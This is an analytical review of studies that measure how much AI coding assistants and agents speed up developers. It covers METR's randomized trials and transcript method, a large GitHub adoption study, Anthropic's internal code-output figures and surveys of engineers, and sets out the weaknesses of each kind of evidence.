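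Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI code took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

METR cautions that the trial was too small to test these explanations separately. But all five are consistent with its view that AI could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, even in early 2025.

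### Objections to the trial

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) describes METR's result as hard to generalise because there were few participants and their tasks varied widely. Randomizing tasks protects the estimate from bias, but it doesn't make the 16 developers representative. METR also calculated its interval by treating the 246 tasks as separate observations, so the interval mostly reflects chance in the tasks and gives little indication of how a different 16 developers would have done. METR itself denies that the result applies to most software developers.

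Some critics attributed the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the participants' exposure to such tools varied and that only 44% had used Cursor before. METR replied that those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and that it saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. Much longer practice may therefore help, but one person is too small a sample to show this.

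The tools were also weak by later standards. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) stresses that the agent had limited capabilities and that developers worked alongside it instead of leaving it to finish tasks alone. METR replies that these were frontier models at the time, which answers the criticism that it tested outdated software. But that doesn't make the 0.84x figure a guide to later models, and METR never said it was.

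Developers knew whether they were using AI, so they might have worked harder on no-AI tasks to show they could do better without it. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, a commentary that defends the trial, argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it didn't. The commentary takes more seriously the possibility that the trial encouraged people to overuse AI. Developers reported using AI as normal on only 70 tasks, experimenting with it on 119, and using it as much as possible on 57. Those who used it normally were slowed down less, but still not sped up.

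Longer times could hide a real gain if AI led developers to do a more thorough job. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take. METR regards this as weak evidence of more thorough work, because the difference was not statistically significant and longer code can do the same thing as shorter code. Developers who said AI had expanded the scope of their tasks were also slowed down less than the rest. If extra work explained the longer times, they would be expected to slow down more.

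Errors in the timing probably don't explain the result either. METR found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the screen recordings and 24% using reported times on the same tasks. Extreme assumptions about the missing review times gave slowdowns between 14% and 23%. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished by accident, 7 without AI and 6 with it.

The slowdown therefore looks real for these people, projects and tools, but it is much less certain how far it extended beyond them, even in early 2025.

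### The late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial that METR started in August 2025. Like the early-2025 trial, it randomized tasks that developers chose themselves. Its 57 participants, 10 of whom had taken part in the earlier trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those used before.

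With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits an estimated 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include a small slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented the study as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR had called its data unreliable.

METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants, and treats the trial as very weak evidence of the size of the change. The estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup, but only 10 of the original 16 returned, and they were not a random sample.

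Most of the problems came from people avoiding the no-AI condition. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who refuse are those whom AI helps most, the average benefit measured among the rest underestimates the average for all developers.

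Developers who did take part could still keep tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A single task like that can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 with it, an uplift of 1.99x. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial will measure about 1.05x. Even with all ten tasks included, METR's equation would give only about 1.32x, because it averages proportional changes and gives a short task as much weight as a long one.

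Some of the withheld tasks may be Cadillac tasks, though. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the long task, leaving it out removes 18 hours of apparent savings but much less value. Withheld tasks therefore make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves on the work people now choose, but its estimate of the value they gain may be less far off.

The lower pay probably contributed to the refusals. METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the two changes happened together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

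Unfinished tasks added a further bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average no-AI time is too short and AI looks less useful than it was.

METR judged the remaining problems less severe. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. If they counted the whole wait, the trial would understate the speedup. Measuring only time also misses differences in quality. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

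### Was the result a lower limit?

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower limit on the true effect. The missing people and tasks would make the estimates too low if developers know where AI helps them. The early-2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants were wrong about whether AI helped at all.

The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine how the effect varied in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests that developers had some idea of which tasks suited AI, which supports METR's argument about withheld tasks. The support is weak because TFD settled on the one-hour cutoff after finding that it produced a larger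 difference, and gave no margin of error.

The effect also varied between developers. In a model with a separate effect for each developer, the average saving was 7% and the largest was 25%.

TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data. It first assumed that half of all tasks are missing, and that their savings are larger by the 7-percentage-point gap between the two kinds of task. This raises the average saving from 6% to about 9.5%. It then assumed that half of all developers are missing too, and that they resemble the developer with the largest effect. With the same allowance for missing tasks, these developers save about 28.5% on average. Averaging the two groups of developers gives a saving of roughly 20%, or an uplift of about 1.25x.

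TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't offer 1.25x as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most favourable ones in the data, on which AI reduced the time taken by 12%. The developer who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI had an expected saving of 90% on them. Reanalysing the trial data can't recover effects that large if the tasks were never in the trial.

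### Why the control group disappears

People want to avoid the no-AI condition more as AI becomes more useful. If a list of tasks takes 10 hours with AI, and a trial requires the developer to do half of it by hand, the list takes 11 hours at an uplift of 1.2x, 15 hours at 2x and 55 hours at 10x. A researcher who pays by the hour has to pay for the extra time, and the developer still loses whatever else they could have done with it.

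The people with the highest uplift have the strongest reason to refuse to take part in a trial. If everyone above 2x refused, the measured average could never exceed 2x. It could stay flat from year to year while the true average doubled. The bias is therefore likely to be worst for heavy users of agents, who matter most to forecasters.

Keeping a control group from using AI was already a problem before agents. Microsoft had to end its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for access, even though the tool's estimated uplift was only about 1.3x.

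In discussing the early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues noted that developers who rely on AI might lose some skill at working without it. A later trial would then show a larger speedup partly because the no-AI work had become slower. This bias is opposite in direction to the one caused by developers refusing to work without AI. It also raises the question of whether uplift should be measured against developers who are out of practice or those who never had AI.

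### Other designs

METR has proposed several ways to address these problems. The simplest is to run shorter, more intensive trials and pay developers more. At present levels of uplift, that should bring back some of the reluctant developers, but the trials will cost more as uplift grows. Short trials also leave out long projects, where agents may save the most time.

A trial can also randomize people rather than tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, and could arrange their whole week to suit the tools they had. However, METR expects more developers to refuse, since half of them would lose AI completely, and it expects less precise results. The Copilot trials were indeed imprecise, even with almost 5,000 developers. The 95% interval on their combined estimate runs from about 6% to 46%. Employers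 could require staff to take part, which research sponsors can't do with volunteers. But a company whose engineers had an uplift of 4x would lose three quarters of the control group's output, and an AI company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to that.

Researchers could also return to giving everyone the same task. Participants then can't withhold tasks that suit AI, and the outcomes are easy to compare. But METR criticised this kind of trial for good reason, and the results depend heavily on the choice of task. Time limits can also prevent researchers from measuring uplift. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 participants worked with AI and 14 without it on programming tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every part of the tasks, but only 42% of all participants reached the last part. These completion rates show that AI helped,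 but they don't give the ratio of times needed to calculate uplift.

METR's other proposals do not use a randomized control group. Work records and questionnaires can cover people who would never join a trial, but someone still has to estimate how the work would have gone without AI. Tests of AI agents working alone do not require human participants, and METR continues to build them. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

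In November 2026 METR tried a compromise in which nobody had to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

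The 1.8x compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working by hand, Fable 5's uplift would be about 3.6x, but METR would need a no-AI group to measure Opus 4.6's uplift. The comparison may still be useful to forecasters, who need to know how fast uplift is growing as well as how high it is. A series of such trials could track that growth from model to model, but only on tasks like this one. Making a program run faster has a clear numerical score, unlike much of a researcher's job.

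## Code output, product releases and agent transcripts

Software work leaves records even when no one is running a trial. Version-control systems log each commit, a saved set of related changes to a codebase, and coding agents save transcripts of their sessions. These records are plentiful and include work by heavy agent users who avoid trials. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all commits on GitHub, the main site for hosting code.

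Nobody in these records was required to work without AI, so researchers need a substitute for the no-AI case. They can use the same people's earlier output, which works if nothing else about the people or their work has changed. They can use people who lack the tool, which works if the two groups' output would have followed the same trend without it. Or they can estimate how long the finished work would have taken by hand, which works if the estimates are accurate and someone would have done the work without AI. Records of output also rarely include hours worked. A developer who enjoys working with agents and starts coding at weekends will produce more code per week, which looks like uplift even if they produce no more per hour.

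### Comparing adopters with developers from a year earlier

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses other developers as the no-AI case. It covers more than 100,000 people on GitHub, combining public records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot. It compares autocomplete with two later kinds of tool. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own machine, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

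The researchers dated each person's adoption of AI tools from the traces this left. They identified autocomplete use by a Copilot subscription that began in 2022, because Copilot offered no other AI tool then. They identified Claude Code by a configuration file called CLAUDE.md, and autonomous agents by the bot name or distinctive label on their pull requests.

The researchers then paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. People often try new tools at the start of a busy spell, so the researchers used the pull request to find developers who were also busy. They went back a year because developers who show no sign of AI use in 2025 may be using it privately. But many developers already had autocomplete and chatbots in 2024, so the estimates for agents are closer to a gain over older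 AI tools than to a gain over no AI.

The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption, then subtracted the match's ratio from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, and the match goes from 4 to 5, the effect is 2.5 − 1.25, or a 125% increase. They preferred the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 because output surges in the first weeks while people experiment.

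Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents added commits equal to 34% of the developer's earlier output. Adding the three gives an increase of about 180%, or 2.8 times the original output. No single group went from no AI to all three tools, since the autocomplete estimate comes from 2022 and the others from 2025. If the agents' percentage gains apply to output already raised by autocomplete, the total is about 3.3 times the original.

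These figures average each developer's percentage increase, so they overstate the rise in total output when the least active developers gain most, as they did here. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to a 90% increase, or 1.9x. That is probably a better guide to full-time engineers than 2.8x, though it is still based on commit counts, which don't measure value.

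Busy spells could still explain part of the effect, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a 23% increase in commits from Docker, which packages software. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat 23% as the upper limit of this bias. The estimate for interactive agents is far above 23%, but the 36% estimate for autocomplete is not. The researchers also describe the autocomplete result as consistent with the randomized Copilot trials, but those trials counted pull requests, for which this study's estimate is 11%. The trials' interval of 6% to 46% includes both 11% and 36%, so agreement with it is a weak check.

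Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, its effect on output declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the increase to better models, because users' growing skill would be expected to raise output more gradually.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are numbered versions that a project publishes for others to use.

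| Output per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3x |

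Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish one themselves.

The researchers explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and the human effort at the next stays the same, then

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

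The parameter θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in its input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the formula predicts 1.54x as many files, close to the measured 1.51x. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09x as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10x.

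With σ this low, human effort is such a severe bottleneck that an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. Interactive agents raised it by 187%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped turn lines into files. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylized. They fitted its two free parameters to five data points from a 2022 tool, and the model assumes that developers don't spend the time they save on review.

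The evidence on releases is also weaker than the evidence on code. The analysis includes only people who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. Releases rose by 29% for this group, but by about 1% for users of Copilot's interactive agent and not at all for Codex users. Releases also vary in size. A project that publishes every month could put twice as much into each version without changing the count, so 1.3x may understate the gain in what users receive.

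Demirer and colleagues looked for that gain in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But each month's new apps did not attract more ratings or downloads in total during their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79% to 86%.

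The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention for new apps than before. Only poor quality would mean developers' extra output was worth little. The usage data stop in early 2026 and leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what engineers at AI companies produce. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that the findings reflect workflows from before AI. If so, releases could rise further as companies reorganise, even without better models.

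### Anthropic's 8x

*When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Merged code is code accepted into the company's shared codebase. The figure has no comparison group other than the company's own past.

The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise. Lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could both suggest and run code, and climbed faster in 2026. Kwa gives the multiples as 2.5x in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and then 8x. The four flat years make it less likely that output would have reached 8x without AI.

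The average also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic divides by the number of active contributors, defined as anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. Salespeople who start merging an occasional fix lower the average, and if occasional coders stop, it rises without anyone becoming more productive. Kwa thinks a loss of occasional coders is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

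Anthropic also reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. That share can't be converted into an uplift, because an engineer could let Claude write all their code and still merge no more than before.

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to inflate the count. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Demirer and colleagues' model would predict.

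In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic reports that code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If this figure and the earlier 8x count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising 1.4x in the quarter before. A change in counting could explain part of the jump. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" to its codebase, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

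Data on pull requests would help show how much of the increase comes from more finished changes and how much from longer ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on METR's report, says that METR's investigators had counts of both lines and pull requests for Anthropic and some of its research teams. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything the investigators wrote.

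### Verbosity

Some of the extra code may be the same functionality written in more lines. METR's early-2025 trial offers a way to measure this because it randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Kwa compared completed pull requests from the 10 developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), an estimate Kwa calls "sketchy".

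Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.83 gives about 4.4x. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 6.6x and 3.1x. The correction may be too large, because some of the extra lines in the trial could have been useful tests or documentation. It may also be wrong for 2026, because the developers in the trial used much older models.

Kwa argues from the quarterly figures that verbosity inflates Anthropic's count by no more than about 2x. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was at 2.5x, and anecdotes suggest that the later Mythos and Fable models are not much wordier than Opus, so most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x would be additional functionality. The argument is weaker if engineers no longer read the code closely enough to notice and trim the excess, which Kwa concedes could happen when coding is very fast.

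In the study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose about six times as much as commits, well beyond the trial's range for verbosity. The researchers reply that verbosity can't inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases. Developers could inflate those counts by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but lines per commit did not fall after adoption. Verbosity is therefore a serious problem for any estimate based on lines and a minor one for the study's other results. Correcting for length does not remove code that works but has little value, such as the product of a Cadillac task.

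### METR's transcript method

Counts of code don't show how long anyone worked. METR tried to estimate time directly from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. For each person and each day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR estimated the time a person spent with AI by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person typed in several sessions. This method can overestimate the time, because a single short message adds ten minutes, or underestimate it, because ten minutes of reading without typing add nothing.

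To estimate the time the work would have taken without AI, METR had GPT-4o summarise what the agent did in each session, keeping the actual code changes. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. METR instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

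Suppose someone types messages in 12 different ten-minute windows during a day, which counts as 2 hours of their time. If the judge estimates that the successful work would have taken 10 hours by hand, the factor for that day is 5x.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated 8 more from the resulting pull requests and issue descriptions. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the judge ranked tasks sensibly, but the correlation would be just as high if the judge had doubled every estimate. In most of the 34 cases, the judge gave a longer time than the human. The human figures are also guesses, since nobody had done the tasks without AI.

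The seven people's average savings factors ran from 2.1x to 11.6x. Allowing for day-to-day variation, METR gives the range as about 1.5x to 13x. It concludes that the method can distinguish savings of 1x from savings of 10x or 100x, but can't give a precise figure for an individual.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR expects each person's true uplift to be lower than their factor because people use agents for things they would otherwise have skipped. Of the 8 pull requests that one staff member assessed, 3.5 were work they wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so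 the four-year estimate presumably overstates their value.

The judge probably also overestimates how long the work would have taken without AI. It tends to count a session as successful if the user closes it without complaining. It assesses each transcript separately, so it can count work that a later session undid or repeated. It also estimates the time a general software engineer would need, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When METR asked several of them how much faster AI had made them on a given day, every answer was below the method's estimate for that person.

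The transcripts also cover only part of the day. One staff member had a factor of 3.9x but used Claude Code for only about 2 hours on the days they used it. If the other 6 hours of an 8-hour day went no faster, the uplift on that day's tasks was about 1.7x.

METR calls the bound soft because a person's overall uplift could exceed the factor if AI saves them even more time on work outside Claude Code, such as writing or research in a chatbot. METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

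Better estimates of hours would not show how much the work was worth. Anthropic has tried to value Claude Code tasks by comparing them with freelance job posts. Prices are a closer measure of value than hours, but they reflect what a client would pay for such a job, which may be more than it was worth to the person who ran the session.

### Several agents at once

The person with the highest factor also had the highest agent concurrency, which is the number of AI agents a person has working at once. METR averaged it over the periods when at least one agent was active. The table counts only main agents, not the subagents they start.

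| Staff member | Main agents at once | Hours per active day | Time savings factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

Running agents concurrently raises the factor because the method adds up the work of all the agents but counts the person's time once. If an agent completes 4 hours' worth of work per hour of supervision, and a person supervises two such agents in the same hour, the factor goes from 4x to 8x.

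Staff member A worked this way. His detailed plans, which included instructions for checking the results, sometimes let an agent run alone for one to three hours or more, and he started other sessions in the meantime. He often had more than ten terminal sessions open. In his most extreme transcript, which had a factor of 196x, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this job would take 785 minutes by hand.

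Concurrency can't account for the whole difference between people. A ran 2.2 times as many agents as G but had a factor 5.5 times as high. A may also have chosen more suitable tasks, written better instructions or taken on more work of low value. With seven people and no random assignment, METR can't establish that running more agents caused the larger savings.

If concurrency matters, trials that give developers one task at a time will underestimate uplift for people who normally run several agents. METR's first trial had this design. METR now wants to let participants work on several tasks at once, or take on larger tasks that they can divide among agents.

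Concurrency has probably grown greatly since January 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That is nearly six agents for each of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September, though some agents may have had nobody actively supervising them. The transcript method works less well when many agents run at once. As people type fewer messages for each piece of work, the measured time with AI approaches zero, and the factor can rise without limit even if the work is no more valuable.

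### Using the records in a forecast

Anthropic's counts are more useful for the trend in output than for its level. If AI code is always 1.83 times as long as human code, the 8x is too high by that factor, but the rise from 5.8x to 8x is still 1.4x. This comparison is valid only if the company keeps counting the same way, which is uncertain for the 45x figure. Kwa also prefers output to direct estimates of coding speed as a starting point for calculating a researcher's overall uplift. Output reflects how much time people choose to spend coding once it becomes faster, and that choice is evidence of how valuable the extra code is. The inference fails if people write more code because coding has become more fun.

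Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI tools caused a rise in output, and the only evidence here on how much of that rise reaches users. Their estimates apply to people who chose to adopt the tools by the end of 2025 and who work at least partly in public. Engineers at an AI company could have a larger uplift because they have better models, or a smaller one because they were already very active.

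Of these sources, transcripts come closest to measuring uplift as a ratio of times, but only for tasks on which people chose to use an agent. METR suggests testing the method alongside a randomized trial to see how the factor estimated from transcripts relates to measured uplift. If the relationship were stable, researchers could estimate uplift from transcripts without asking more people to work without AI. The value of the extra work would still be unknown, so METR also suggests asking developers how much more they deliver because of AI.

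## What engineers say about their own speedup

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask engineers for their own estimates. Nobody has to work without AI, and a survey can cover meetings, reading and planning, which a code repository doesn't record. METR adds that surveys are easy to run inside AI companies, whose staff use models that outsiders can't get.

The weakness of self-reports is that respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. METR's early-2025 trial found a 40-point gap between developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect. Published surveys have also tended to find larger gains than experiments have. That comparison is rough, though, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better, as METR notes.

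### How the wording changes the answer

METR's example of an engineer whose pull requests take 1 hour with AI instead of 5 shows how much depends on the question. A perfectly accurate engineer in that position would give these answers:

| Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| How much longer would your pre-AI tasks take without AI than with it? | 1.67x |
| How much longer would your present tasks take without AI? | 3x |
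| How many months without AI would you need to match the value of last month's work? | 2.24 |
| What fraction of that value would you have produced without AI? | 45% |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | 2.24 or more |

The months question and the fraction question measure the same quantity, since 1 ÷ 2.24 is about 45%. The number of copies could be higher because several people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. If a survey asks only about a "productivity boost", respondents have to choose which of these questions to answer.

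*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, draws similar distinctions for a whole company. Serial uplift is how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be as productive as it is now. Parallel uplift is how many times more people of the same kind it would need. According to the post, a parallel uplift of 4x is worth much less than a serial uplift of 4x. A third measure is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI, which includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick. A fourth is the share of work that AI does, which is hard to convert into any of the others.

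### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, which were the questions about months, copies and fractions. It defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

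The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. METR asked one of the value questions for three dates, and the medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is a recollection from about a year later, and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. It paid about 70% of the respondents an average of $200. METR warns of significant selection bias, because people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most or hold unusual views on it. The respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only 7 months. Half of them regularly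 used Claude Code. Over a third were academics or PhD students, so the medians are not a direct estimate for engineers at AI companies.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported higher uplift. This may mean that practice helps, but people also use a tool more when it suits their work.

### Do the answers agree with each other?

METR asked about value in three ways, which let it check the answers against one another. The answers were moderately correlated. Those to the months and fraction questions should have been close to reciprocals, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because dividing work between people adds overhead, but did not clearly find this. One explanation is that respondents had a general sense of how much AI helps them and gave roughly that number in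 answer to every question. If so, careful wording improves a survey less than the differences in the table suggest.

METR also gave each response points for signs of poor quality, such as working hours that added up to 150% or more of the total, or more experience with agents than with language models. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no points. Most of the main results change little with a stricter or looser cutoff, though the median for speed can change.

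METR describes the answers as broadly consistent. Consistent answers show that people have a fairly stable belief about their uplift, but such a belief can be wrong, as it was for the developers in the early-2025 trial.

METR's own employees reported less value uplift than any other group in the survey. METR suggests that, because they know about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedup, they may have adjusted their answers towards the truth, or adjusted them too far. Their work may also be different, or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they adjusted towards the truth. That would imply that the other groups' medians are too high, but the survey can't distinguish this explanation from the alternatives.

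### The highest answers and the price of giving up AI

Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case. It could see public results of two respondents' work and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Two others described their agents doing work that seemed beyond what METR thought agents could do. One respondent did appear to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

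In this informal check, none of the seven answers held up as a tenfold rise in value. The people who ran it already suspected that such answers were too high, and they checked only the top of the range. The survey's main results are medians, which depend very little on how extreme the highest answers are, so correcting all seven would barely change them.

The median respondent to METR's question about the value of AI said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Someone with an uplift of 1.4x would lose the same share of their output without AI (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.29), though the match may be a coincidence. At 2x, the loss would be 50%.

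The agreement with the low end of the value estimates is weak evidence for those estimates. Employers receive most of the benefit when an employee gets more done, so what the employee would pay need not match the value of the extra work. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. METR also didn't know the salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. For a future survey, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that the answers have consequences, and asking what the employer would pay.

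### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its own staff about uplift repeatedly, usually when it was assessing a new model.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Claude models then in use | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 with a figure | 1.25x (median) |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2x (median), 3.2x (mean) |
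| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 130 | About 4x (geometric mean) |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Informal polls | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Informal Slack polls | About 12x |

Anthropic's survey of its staff in August 2025 was the most thorough. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, the company combined it with 53 interviews and Claude Code usage data. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work. According to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), they estimated their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20% a year earlier, and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, which makes that share new tasks in METR's sense.

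Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a much smaller survey, of seven researchers who had used early versions of the model. One gave no number. The others estimated gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, for a median of 1.25x. Four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code rather than to the improvement over the previous model.

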